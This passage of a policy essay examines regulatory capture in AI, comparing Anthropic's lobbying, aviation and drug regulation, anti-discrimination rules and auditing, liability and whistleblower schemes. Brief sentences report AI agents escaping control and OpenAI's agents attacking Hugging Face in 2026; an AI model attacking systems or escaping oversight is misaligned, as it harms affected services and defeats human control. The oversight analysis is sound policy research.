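The exemption is a strong reply to what Sacks said about start-ups, but Anthropic could still gain an advantage over its large rivals. One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that big companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that only their competitors have to spend more. Suppose the law costs Anthropic an extra $1 million a year because it already publishes a safety plan, and costs a less careful rival $20 million. Anthropic's advantage would be $19 million a year, or about 0.2% of revenue for a rival that takes in $10 billion. So small an advantage would be an unlikely motive for a sophisticated strategy.

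Anthropic's letters on SB 1047 don't fit the accusation that AI companies want rules that burden their rivals well either. A company with that aim would have defended the bill's toughest parts, and Anthropic asked California to remove most of them. The letters fit the first accusation against the industry better. They also fit the staffer's more modest theory, since Anthropic wanted to keep the requirement for safety plans, which it already wrote, and drop duties it would have found awkward.

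Even if Sacks was right about Anthropic's motives, he would still have to show that the law harmed the public. DuPont stood to gain from the ban on CFCs, but the ban still protected the ozone layer.

### When companies disagree

Some AI companies may want weak rules, and some may want rules that keep out competitors, but neither motive describes the whole industry. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is hard to explain if every company wants weak rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which covered only very expensive models, when they should have welcomed it if they wanted to keep out competitors.

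Disagreement among the companies can also make capture harder, because each gives legislators a reason to doubt the others. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers lack expertise and have to ask the dominant companies for it, and that these companies are not neutral. OpenAI argued that SB 1047 would "stifle innovation and push talent out of California", according to Linklaters. Anthropic, which the law would also have bound, said the amended bill's burden was feasible. A legislator who couldn't judge OpenAI's claim could at least see that a direct competitor disagreed.

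Disagreement among AI companies helps the public only on the points they dispute. Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about whether SB 1047 should pass, but neither wanted California to penalise a developer for an inadequate safety plan before any harm was likely, and legislators removed that power from the bill. The public most needs other well-informed advocates when the companies agree, but it has few. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry groups employed 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023.

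### Evidence from the next bills

The most useful evidence would be the messages and marked-up drafts that companies sent to legislators and governors' offices. We know a lot about SB 1047 only because Anthropic's letters became public. Wei and colleagues report that many companies are much less supportive of regulation in private than in public, so the private drafts might change our assessment. The case for capture would be much stronger if Hochul's office copied the smaller penalties from a company's draft, and weaker if her staff proposed them first.

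How companies lobby on new bills can show whether they meant the reasons they gave. In August 2024, Anthropic told Newsom that detailed safety rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once best practices were better established. That period has now begun. Amodei has since called for blocking powers and compulsory waits, which would burden Anthropic far more than publishing a safety plan. If the company lobbies for them in Congress when a bill is close to passing, Sacks's charge will look weaker, especially if the final text would slow Anthropic more than its rivals. If it supports them in essays but asks committees to remove them, critics who accuse the industry of weakening its own rules will have a stronger case.

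## What regulation has delivered on safety and equity

A law that lobbyists have weakened can still save lives, so we should also judge regulators by their results. The main rules for frontier AI are too new to have produced results. But officials have regulated aircraft and medicines for decades, under pressure from rich companies and with their own careers to think about. Their record on safety is good, with some terrible exceptions. Their record on equity is weaker, and legislators have cut back or postponed several AI rules meant to protect people with little power.

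### Flying

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated the risk of dying on a commercial flight worldwide. The table combines the figures that Fortune (2025) and MIT News report from their study.

| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–87 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 1 in 7.9 million |
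| 2018–22 | 1 in 13.7 million |

Flying became 39 times safer, with the risk halving about every nine years. The risk kept falling after the US government stopped controlling fares in 1978.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to regulators. Engines, radar and flight simulators improved over the same period, and airlines have their own reasons to avoid crashes. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney's *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (1989) found that an airline's share price fell after crashes that were its own fault, but not after other crashes. But Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), which studied 35 American airlines between 1957 and 1986, found that less profitable ones tended to have more accidents. That fits the argument that companies under financial pressure cut safety, and suggests that concern for their reputation alone doesn't stop them.

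The effect of a single rule is easier to see. In 1986 an airliner and a small plane collided over Cerritos, a suburb of Los Angeles, killing 82 people. Congress then required airlines to install equipment that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them whether to climb or descend. For about three decades after airlines had installed it, no American airliner had a fatal midair collision. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. They were too low for the equipment to tell pilots to climb or descend. Investigators found that planes and helicopters had come extremely close near the airport 85 times in about three years. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, had the data and hadn't acted on it.

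The Boeing 737 MAX is a worse failure. Boeing rushed to update its 737 because its rival Airbus was selling a more efficient plane. The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down on the signal of a single sensor. The FAA certified the plane in March 2017. The software forced down two planes after sensors failed, one in October 2018 and another in March 2019. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that 189 people died in the first crash and 157 in the second.

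The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees do certification work on its behalf. According to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, congressional investigators found that this arrangement compromised the FAA's oversight, and that the agency sometimes overruled its own technical experts. The investigators blamed Boeing's engineers and managers, but also "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). Democratic staff wrote the report, but Boeing's admission in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the 737 Max's software supports its criticism of the company.

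Boeing had a financial reason to play down the software, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if the MAX required simulator training. The FAA's behaviour after the first crash is harder to excuse. Its own analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the software, yet the agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. After the second crash, China and the EU grounded the MAX before the FAA did.

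Still, both crashes fall within 2018–22, the safest period in the table. Regulators grounded the plane in the US for 20 months, and Congress tightened the certification rules in 2020. The EU's rules for frontier AI rely at least as much as the FAA does on companies checking themselves.

### Medicines

In 1937 an American company, Massengill, sold a liquid antibiotic made with a poisonous solvent. It had tested the medicine's flavour but not its safety, because no law required it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children. In 1938 Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

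This law helped protect Americans from thalidomide, a sedative that damaged the limbs of thousands of babies in other countries. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the drug for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for more evidence while the manufacturer pressed her to approve it. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, points out that the FDA never rejected the drug and might eventually have approved it. Kelsey's delay still kept it off the market until the harm became known.

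Congress responded in 1962 with a stricter law. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and wait for the FDA's approval. The Cato Institute quotes drug researchers who think even this law wouldn't have kept thalidomide off the market.

The best-known attempt to measure the 1962 law's harms came from Peltzman, the economist who later defended Stigler's theory. His model predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the prescription market two years earlier. According to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), the model fitted the years before 1962 well and predicted about 41 new drugs a year afterwards. The actual number of drugs with a new chemical formula fell from 42 a year in 1951–62 to 16 a year in 1963–70. By this estimate, the law kept out about 25 new drugs a year, or 61% of those companies would otherwise have introduced.

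He then asked what those drugs would have been worth. If a patient would pay $50 for a drug that costs $20, buying it leaves her $30 better off. If the drug is useless, she wastes $20. The law therefore benefits patients overall only if the waste it prevents exceeds the benefits it blocks. Peltzman judged waste largely by whether doctors kept prescribing a drug, since he expected them to abandon drugs that didn't work. He also used experts' ratings.

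Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, concluded that under the 1962 drug amendments patients lost far more from missing good drugs than they saved by avoiding bad ones. He estimated that the net effect was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic account, puts the net cost at $300–400 million a year and says the law doubled the cost of developing a drug.

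Prescriptions were a poor guide to how much money patients were wasting on ineffective drugs, because many patients recover anyway and doctors often can't tell which drugs work. The 1962 law led the FDA to review older drugs. By 1984 it had reached a decision on most of 3,443 products and found 1,051 of them, or 31%, ineffective. Doctors had prescribed many of these for years.

In his model, Peltzman also attributes the whole drop to the law. Economists who compared the US with Britain, where the rules were milder, found that drug research became less productive there too, but the decline was about half as steep. By that comparison, American regulation still had a large negative effect, but a smaller one than Peltzman estimated.

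More recent evidence supports Peltzman on the value of speed. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval of Covid vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". But the companies still had to test those vaccines on tens of thousands of people, so this supports making decisions faster rather than dropping the tests.

The FDA has also sped up when people could see who was dying from delay. In 1988 AIDS patients and their supporters protested outside its headquarters, and in 1992 it created a faster route for drugs against serious diseases. So the fear of blame can also make officials hurry. Daniel Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that FDA officials worked hard to protect the agency's reputation. Wanting to look competent, even for selfish reasons, can lead officials to do their jobs well, as long as outsiders can tell whether they are.

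Under looser rules, some companies have sold dietary supplements containing hidden drugs. Since 1994, American sellers have not needed to prove that a supplement works or get approval before selling it. Between 2007 and 2016, the FDA found hidden drugs in 776 supplements, including the active ingredient of Viagra in pills for sexual enhancement.

Peltzman's study is about the requirement to prove that drugs work, not the older requirement to show that they are safe. Even if he was entirely right, the equivalent for AI would be a case against making developers prove that a chatbot is useful, not against making them check whether it helps people build weapons.

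### What frontier AI lacks

Aviation regulators improved partly because they had many accidents to learn from. They can also soon tell whether flying is getting safer, because a death risk of 1 in 13.7 million per boarding still means about 290 deaths in a year with 4 billion boardings.

Suppose each new frontier model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. After 20 releases, there is an 82% chance that nothing has happened, so a lazy regulator would probably have the same clean record as a diligent one. We would need about 300 releases without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the risk was below 1% per release. By then the models would be so different that the old record might be weak evidence about new ones.

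Smaller failures happen more often, and investigators could study the 2026 attacks by AI agents much as they study near misses between planes. But engineers understand how a near miss becomes a crash, while nobody yet knows whether preventing small escapes by AI agents also prevents large ones.

The victims of AI can also be hard to see. Everyone knows when a plane has crashed, but someone who loses her savings to a scam may never learn that an AI model wrote the messages. A job applicant rejected by a computer usually doesn't find out why. So even officials who want to look good have little to gain from helping these victims.

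### Will a democracy share the benefits?

Legislators fly and take medicine, so safety rules protect them too. They are much less likely to have an algorithm reject them for a cleaning job, so self-interest will probably make them care about equity only if voters demand it.

Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard explained how majority voting might lead to redistribution in *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (1981). Suppose five people earn 10, 20, 30, 50 and 140. The average is 50, but the middle person earns 30. If the government taxes everyone at the same rate and shares the money equally, the three people who earn less than the average gain. They vote for the tax, and it passes because they are a majority.

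They won't vote for a tax of 100%, because people work less when taxes are higher. If every 10 points of tax reduce everyone's earnings by 5%, the middle voter does best with a tax of 25%, which raises her income from 30 to about 30.6. A 50% tax would take her back to 30. But if AI raises the richest person's earnings from 140 to 190, she does best with a tax of 50%, which raises her income to 33.75. On this theory, if an AI boom enriched a few people, a democracy would tax them more.

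Real democracies often don't behave this way. The US has more unequal earnings than many European countries but redistributes less. The economic historian Peter Lindert calls this the Robin Hood paradox. Poor people vote less often, and many voters don't choose policies based on personal gain.

In *Director's Law of Public Income Redistribution* (1970), Stigler developed his colleague Aaron Director's claim that governments spend mainly to benefit the middle class and raise much of the money from the rich and the poor. In the example, the people who earn 20, 30 and 50 are also a majority, and they could vote for cheap universities that the poorest person's children are unlikely to attend. With AI, the same majority might vote to protect office jobs and do nothing for cleaners.

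Others think the rich get their way. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared American opinion on 1,779 policies proposed between 1981 and 2002 with what the government then did. They found that the views of people with average incomes had almost no effect once they accounted for the views of the affluent and of interest groups. The government adopted about 18% of the changes that about one in five affluent people supported, and about 45% of those that four in five supported.

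Average and affluent Americans usually want the same things, which weakens this finding. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) reanalysed the data and found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 policies. The affluent won 53% of those disagreements. But Gilens and Page counted people near the 90th percentile of income as affluent, not billionaires, so the data don't measure how often the founder of an AI company gets what he wants.

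This research suggests that a law is safer when middle-class voters benefit from it too. It doesn't show that democracies always neglect the poor, and old-age pensions and public healthcare have helped many of them.

### Three rules for the weaker party

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American law against discrimination by AI. The law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would have required companies to take "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination when software helped decide who got a job, a loan or medical care. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it before it took effect.

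| | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| **Preventing discrimination** | Duty of reasonable care | No such duty, but older discrimination laws still apply |
| **Internal checks** | Impact assessments and a risk management programme | Records, which companies keep for three years |
| **People the software turns down** | Notice and a way to challenge the decision | Notice, an explanation within 30 days, correction of false data and human review |
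| **Start** | June 2026, after a delay | January 2027 |

The right to human review has a large gap because the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires companies to offer it only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The state attorney general enforces the law but must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before taking action. The law gives people no new right to sue if a company fails to notify them.

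Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Anti-Discrimination Law Is Dead Before It Ever Took Effect* (2026) recounts the act's final weeks. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April, arguing that the act would force it to make its model Grok express the state's views on fairness. The US Justice Department moved to join the case against Colorado, and a judge suspended enforcement on 27 April with the state's agreement. Legislators introduced the replacement four days later and passed it by votes of 34 to 1 and 57 to 6, without waiting for a ruling.

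Olson's theory fits this well, since a few companies with large stakes fought the law, while its beneficiaries were scattered job applicants who didn't know they needed it. But Governor Jared Polis had signed the act with reservations in 2024 and asked legislators to improve it, so pressure from xAI wasn't the only cause. The act's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, also wrote the replacement. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) quotes him as saying he was "maybe a little bit ahead of" his time.

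The law that replaced Colorado's AI Act may protect people better than it appears to. Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing And Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes the new law as "far from gutting the protections". Companies can't use contracts to shift liability for discrimination, so they may keep assessing their software to protect themselves in court.

New York City's experience is less encouraging. Since 2023 the city has required employers that use certain hiring software to publish an audit of its bias. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found only 18 audits. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so we can't tell how many broke it.

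The EU has kept its main rules for high-risk AI but postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027. They cover, among other things, software that companies use to hire, monitor and dismiss workers. Rules for AI inside products such as medical devices and toys will follow in August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the bodies writing the technical standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard only in October 2026.

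That is a reasonable excuse, but no such standards exist for general-purpose models either, and the EU let those rules take effect on time, with a code of practice for developers to follow instead. It could have tried the same with hiring software, though this would have been harder because far more companies make and use it. The delay also creates a loophole. Software on the market before the new date is exempt unless its maker later changes the design significantly, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A company therefore has a reason to release its hiring software in November 2027 rather than January 2028.

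California instead added a protection. From July 2027, an employer may not fire or discipline someone solely because software recommends it. If the employer relies "primarily" on the software, a person has to confirm the decision using other information or the data behind it. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) notes that the law doesn't define "primarily", so an employer might claim that the software was just one of several factors.

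Governor Newsom had vetoed a broader version in 2025 that also covered hiring, promotions and independent contractors. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) reports that legislators removed protections for gig workers, such as app-based delivery drivers. California's labour unions backed the final law. It therefore gave some protection to employees with a strong lobby and none to people with less bargaining power, as Olson and Director would have predicted.

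By early December 2026 none of these three rules had taken effect, so we can compare them only with what companies were already doing. An OECD survey cited by ITPro found that 90% of American managers had at least one tool that automates part of management. Some companies correct unfair software without an AI law. Amazon, for example, abandoned an experimental hiring program that had marked down CVs containing the word "women's". But the public learned of this only because people who had worked on the project told Reuters, and Amazon was already subject to ordinary discrimination law.

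### Who gains from a human in the loop

California's firing law requires a human to check the software, but that person doesn't need a professional licence. According to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*, Newsom also signed a law that bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, and another that stops lawyers from handing their core work over entirely to AI.

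The hospital rule benefits patients if the AI is worse than the doctor, but it benefits doctors either way. The rule may still be a good one in 2026, when hospitals might be tempted to use an unreliable program because it is cheap. But doctors will have a reason to defend it long after it has stopped helping patients.

The danger to equity is greatest when a rule prevents people from using AI on their own. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the US, estimated in *The Justice Gap* (2022) that poor Americans get no help, or too little, with 92% of their serious civil legal problems. If a chatbot can write a decent letter to a landlord for almost nothing, but a rule requires a lawyer to approve it and the lawyer charges $300, many tenants will go without the letter. California's rule applies to lawyers, so a tenant can still ask a chatbot herself.

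Illinois went further in 2025 by banning AI therapy without a licensed professional, with fines of up to $10,000. The law has a real safety rationale, because some chatbots have responded dangerously to suicidal users. But it took effect immediately, while job applicants in Colorado were still waiting for their protection. A few examples can't prove that legislators act faster for professions, but they are consistent with Ball's warning about professional lobbies.

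One test of such a rule is whether an AI system could ever satisfy it by outperforming people. If independent tests showed that a program missed fewer tumours than doctors, a rule meant to protect patients would let hospitals rely on it, while one meant to protect doctors would still require their signature.

### Results to look for

Colorado is a good place to test whether the weaker rules help anyone. Researchers could send employers pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's age or apparent race, before and after January 2027, and do the same in a similar state without such a law. If the gap in replies shrinks only in Colorado, the law probably helped.

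They should also count how often human reviewers reverse the software's decisions in Colorado and California. A rate near zero could mean that the software is accurate or that the reviewers approve whatever it recommends. Someone independent would have to re-examine a sample of the cases to find out which.

The EU's postponed rules on AI in hiring are now due to apply in December 2027. According to Legal 500, legislators fixed the new dates without tying them to the missing standards. If legislators postpone the hiring rules again but keep the safety duties on frontier developers, that will be better evidence that they protect safety more reliably than equity.

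Researchers could test the EU rules' effect on frontier safety by comparing incidents involving released models, which the rules cover, with incidents involving the same companies' internal models, which may be exempt. Reported incidents will probably rise at first as companies get used to reporting them, so serious incidents that outsiders can confirm are a better measure. Companies already test products more carefully before selling them, so a gap between the two groups wouldn't prove much. But if the gap widened after August 2026, when the Commission's power to fine developers began, the rules would be a likely reason.

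## Arrangements that depend less on officials' good will

A club that doesn't fully trust its treasurer can require a second signature on every cheque. The treasurer is no more honest than before, but stealing the club's money now takes two dishonest people.

Legislators could design AI regulation to work even if officials, executives and auditors mostly look after themselves. They have at least five ways to do this: an agency set up early, competing certifiers, outside audits, liability with insurance, and whistleblower protection. For each, we should ask whose self-interest keeps it working, what people must be able to see, and how it could fail.

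### An agency created early

Callander suggests creating an AI agency before the industry is strong enough to shape it. He asks how different finance would look if the US had set up its Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before the malpractice of the 2000s. Legislators would decide in advance whether lawyers, economists or engineers should run the AI agency. They would also give one agency clear authority over AI, because companies that face several agencies with overlapping powers can seek out the friendliest.

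Rules that make laws hard to change would give the agency some protection. An industry that wanted to weaken it would usually need 60 votes in the US Senate. But the same rule makes the agency hard to create and would also protect a captured agency from reform.

The later history of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau shows that a president can still control an agency designed to be independent. Congress created the bureau in 2010 and funded it through the Federal Reserve so that hostile legislators couldn't easily cut off its money. The president could dismiss its director only for good reason, until the Supreme Court struck down that limit in 2020. In February 2025 a new acting director told the staff to stop nearly all their work, although Congress had not repealed the law that created the bureau. A president would have even more reason to control an agency that could block AI models,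 because he could use it against companies that had quarrelled with him.

An early agency also has to write rules for technology that nobody has seen yet. Winter and Bullock want regulators, not legislators, to define a frontier model, because a definition in a statute goes out of date. California's legislature passed SB 1047 with a threshold of $100 million in training costs. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind its R1 system. An agency could have updated the threshold faster than the legislature, but it could also have changed it to exempt a company it favored. It is therefore more important for officials to publish their reasons when they have more freedom to adapt the rules.

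### Certifiers that compete

Ball would replace the single agency with several private certifiers. His scheme works like this:

1. A legislature sets up a commission, which licenses private certifiers that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry.
2. A developer can sign up with a certifier or stay out of the scheme.
3. The certifier publishes standards for safety and security and audits the developer once a year.
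4. A certified developer is protected from claims for injury or property damage when someone else misuses its model. It loses this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
5. The certifier can withdraw the protection if the developer doesn't meet its standards.
6. The commission regularly audits the certifiers and can take away a negligent one's licence. Every developer that used that certifier then loses its protection.

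Developers join because they fear lawsuits, and certifiers try to keep their costs down to attract customers. Ball includes the last rule because developers might otherwise all choose the most lenient certifier.

Suppose protection from lawsuits is worth $50 million a year to a developer, and a lenient certifier would save it $10 million. If the lenient certifier has a 30% chance of losing its licence, the developer can expect to lose $15 million, so it should choose a stricter one. If the chance is only 10%, the expected loss is $5 million and the lenient certifier is the better deal. The scheme therefore needs a commission that is willing to revoke licences. But revoking the licence of a certifier that covered the biggest developers would expose all of them to lawsuits at once, including those that had done nothing wrong. Ball calls this a blunt instrument and wants the commission to use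 it only for serious misconduct, so a slightly lax certifier might have little to fear.

Ball took much of his idea from the "regulatory markets" of Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their version, the government sets targets and every company must buy the services of a licensed private regulator, though it can switch regulators. This avoids a weakness in Ball's voluntary scheme, which a reckless developer could stay out of if it wasn't worried about lawsuits. But Ball thinks a voluntary scheme has an advantage too, because if developers prefer ordinary liability, we learn something about how useful the certifiers are.

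Ball's scheme would also limit lawsuits by people who have no say in it. Someone robbed with the help of a certified model could sue the thief but usually not the developer. Ball replies that we don't let fraud victims sue the phone company either. He would consider limiting the protection to smaller harms, such as those below $500 million. The protection would not cover harm from a developer's own use of a model, so OpenAI could still have been sued over its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

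### Who hires the auditor?

California has adopted a much weaker version of this idea. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2026) names Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, as the source of the bill SB 813. In March 2025 the bill offered companies civil immunity for harm caused by certified models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025). Legislators later dropped the legal protection and proposed a state commission to develop standards for auditors (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). In August 2026 they dropped the commission too. The software trade association BSA welcomed the commission's removal but still had significant concerns about the bill.

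Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion law, AB 1405, on 9 September. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both. The laws regulate AI auditors but don't require developers to have an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

Under AB 1405, anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law must register with the state by 2029. Auditors can't check their own earlier work or send someone who was responsible for the same matter at the company within the past 12 months. SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of auditors whose expertise the state has approved. If someone sues a company over harm from its model, an audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A company therefore has some reason to get one, but much less than under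 the original bill. Newsom has ordered officials to open the register in 2027, so there are no audits under these laws to judge yet.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the industry can't "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But a company that wants an audit will still normally choose and pay the auditor. AB 1405 bars auditors with a financial interest that would impair their objectivity. The ban presumably doesn't cover the fee itself, although an auditor who hopes to be hired again also has a financial interest.

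Credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, had the same problem. They originally earned their money from investors, who wanted accurate ratings. In the 1970s they began charging the companies issuing the bonds, who wanted high ratings. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares ratings of the same bonds by Moody's, which made this change in 1970, and Standard & Poor's, which made it in 1974. Between those years, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's. Once it charged issuers too, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

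The results were disastrous when banks began selling bundles of risky mortgages. A bank could approach several agencies and hire the most generous one. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. It later downgraded 83% of those given that rating in 2006. Fees weren't the only cause, since the agencies also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall. But an agency that corrected this mistake when its competitors didn't would have lost customers.

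In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to these securities. The final law ordered a study of the idea first, and issuers still choose their agencies.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that assigning auditors can work. Factories there had to hire their own pollution auditors, who often reported illegal emissions as legal. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how researchers and the state regulator changed the rules for a random group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, rechecked some of their readings and, in the second year, also paid them for accuracy. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

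A similar system for AI could collect a fee from every frontier developer and draw each developer's auditor from a list. An inspector can recheck a chimney in an afternoon, but few people are qualified to recheck an audit of a frontier model, so the system would be harder to run for AI.

### Paying auditors to be careful

Even if the government pays, it can easily reward the wrong behaviour. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, model a regulatory market with good and lax auditors. A good auditor spends 1 more than a lax one and catches 60% of unsafe companies, while a lax auditor catches none. The government has 1.2 to spend per company and can't tell the two kinds apart. Companies can, and the important case is when they take care only if their auditor is good. The auditors then earn:

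| How the government pays | Good auditor | Lax auditor |
|---|---|---|
| The same fee for everyone | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| A bounty for catching an unsafe company | −1 | 0 |
| A fee that the auditor loses if it misses an unsafe company | 0.2 | 0 |

If all auditors receive an equal fee, a lax auditor does better because it saves the cost of doing the job well. A bounty for catching unsafe companies doesn't reward a good auditor whose companies behave safely for fear of being caught. Only the third method, which Bova and colleagues call *vigilant incentives*, makes good auditing worthwhile, because it pays auditors for preventing unsafe behaviour even when there is none to find.

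The fee must exceed the extra cost of being a good auditor divided by 1 − *p*², where *p* is a lax auditor's chance of catching an unsafe company. Suppose that extra cost is 1. If *p* is zero, any fee above 1 is enough. If lax auditors catch half of unsafe companies by luck, the fee must exceed 1.33, because lax auditors will often keep it.

Bova and colleagues then let auditors and companies copy whoever is doing best. Bounties changed almost nothing, as auditors stayed lax and companies took the same risks they would have taken without auditors. Under vigilant incentives, many, but not all, auditors became good and companies became safe. When every company behaves well, an auditor can become lax without being punished, and some companies then become reckless again.

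The method also fails if companies are reckless no matter how good their auditor is. A good auditor then keeps its fee only 36% of the time and loses 0.57 on average, so it stops investing in strict audits. Bova and colleagues see an advantage in this, because they think society is better off without strict audits when the risks are low and speed is valuable, and auditors in their model stop investing in them under those conditions. A government regulator equally able to catch unsafe companies prevents more recklessness but also slows down a lot of useful work.

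That comparison assumes a government that always does its job thoroughly. In Alalawi and colleagues' game, which Bova also worked on, the regulator stopped enforcing the rules because enforcement cost money. If the real regulator does the same, a private market might be safer as well as less strict.

But vigilant incentives also depend on a competent government, because someone has to discover what the auditors missed. When catastrophes are rare, a lax auditor might collect its fee for 20 years before anyone noticed. The government would have to recheck some audits itself, as the regulator did in Gujarat. The number of companies also matters. The model has 50 AI companies, and the published version of Bova's *Both eyes open* (2024) finds that the incentives work less well with about ten, which is still more than there are at the frontier.

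### Lawsuits and insurance

Liability depends on the self-interest of victims, who want compensation, and of companies, which want to avoid paying it. Officials don't have to decide in advance what counts as safe. Ball describes liability as America's default way of governing frontier AI. However, it is expensive. Victims get only about half of the money paid out in American injury cases, and much of the rest goes to lawyers. In a federal scheme for people harmed by vaccines, about 85% goes to the victims. Most liability cases also end in a settlement or dismissal, so a court rarely establishes what happened.

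The greatest weakness of liability is that a company can't pay more than it has, which lawyers call being *judgment-proof*. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, and could halve that risk by spending $2 billion a year. The precaution would prevent an average of $5 billion in damage a year, far more than it costs. But the developer can lose only $50 billion, so its own expected loss would fall by just $250 million a year, and it has no financial reason to spend the $2 billion.

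Governments could make developers buy insurance. An insurer that has to pay for accidents will want to inspect the company and charge it less if it is careful. This works well for cars because insurers see thousands of crashes a year and know which drivers cause them, but they have no such record for AI catastrophes. Ball notes that makers of vaccines and aircraft struggled to get insurance at all when American courts made liability hard to predict in the 1980s. If no insurer would cover AI developers, requiring them to buy insurance would amount to a ban.

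Insurers can run out of money too. Japanese law required the operator of the Fukushima nuclear plant to carry ¥120 billion of cover for the site. After the 2011 accident, the government's estimate of compensation payments reached about ¥7.9 trillion, more than 60 times as much, and the state had to keep the company solvent. An AI disaster could be far more expensive, and taxpayers would then have to cover the losses that insurance didn't, without having received a premium from the developer.

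The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that when a company causes an accident, courts should also punish it for the larger disaster the accident could have become. If an accident causes $10 million in damage but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion, a court could add $1 billion to the damages. The company would then pay for the risk before a disaster left it unable to pay. But judges and juries would have to estimate the chance of disaster, and experts' estimates would differ by far more than a factor of ten.

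### Disclosure and whistleblowers

Public disclosure lets outsiders do some of the regulator's work. Winter and Bullock point out that publishing some details would help thieves or competitors, and they want developers to report those details to the government in confidence instead. Reporting requirements can be light. A rule proposed under President Biden, and later abandoned, would have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

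Employees can often see whether a company follows its safety plan, which outsiders can't, but they risk their careers if they report that it doesn't. California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess, manage or deal with such risks. It doesn't cover an engineer working on something else who sees a colleague switch off a safeguard. Another California law protects her if she reports a violation of the law, but switching off the safeguard may be legal.

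EU law has a similar gap. Since August 2026 it has protected people who report violations of the AI Act, but generally not those who report a danger that breaks no EU law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill from US senator Chuck Grassley, would protect employees who tell the government about a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, whether or not it is illegal. American railway workers already have this kind of protection when they report dangerous conditions.

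Protection only makes speaking up less risky, whereas a reward gives people a selfish reason to do it. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, and 14% in other industries. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had been given significantly different duties.

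Relying on whistleblowers could be harder at AI companies. People who report fraud against the government can be paid a share of the money recovered, but preventing a danger recovers no money, so legislators would have to fund rewards from fines or taxes. Speaking up could also wipe out much of the value of the company shares that many employees own. And if AI agents do more of the work, fewer people will be in a position to notice problems.

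### Promises without a law

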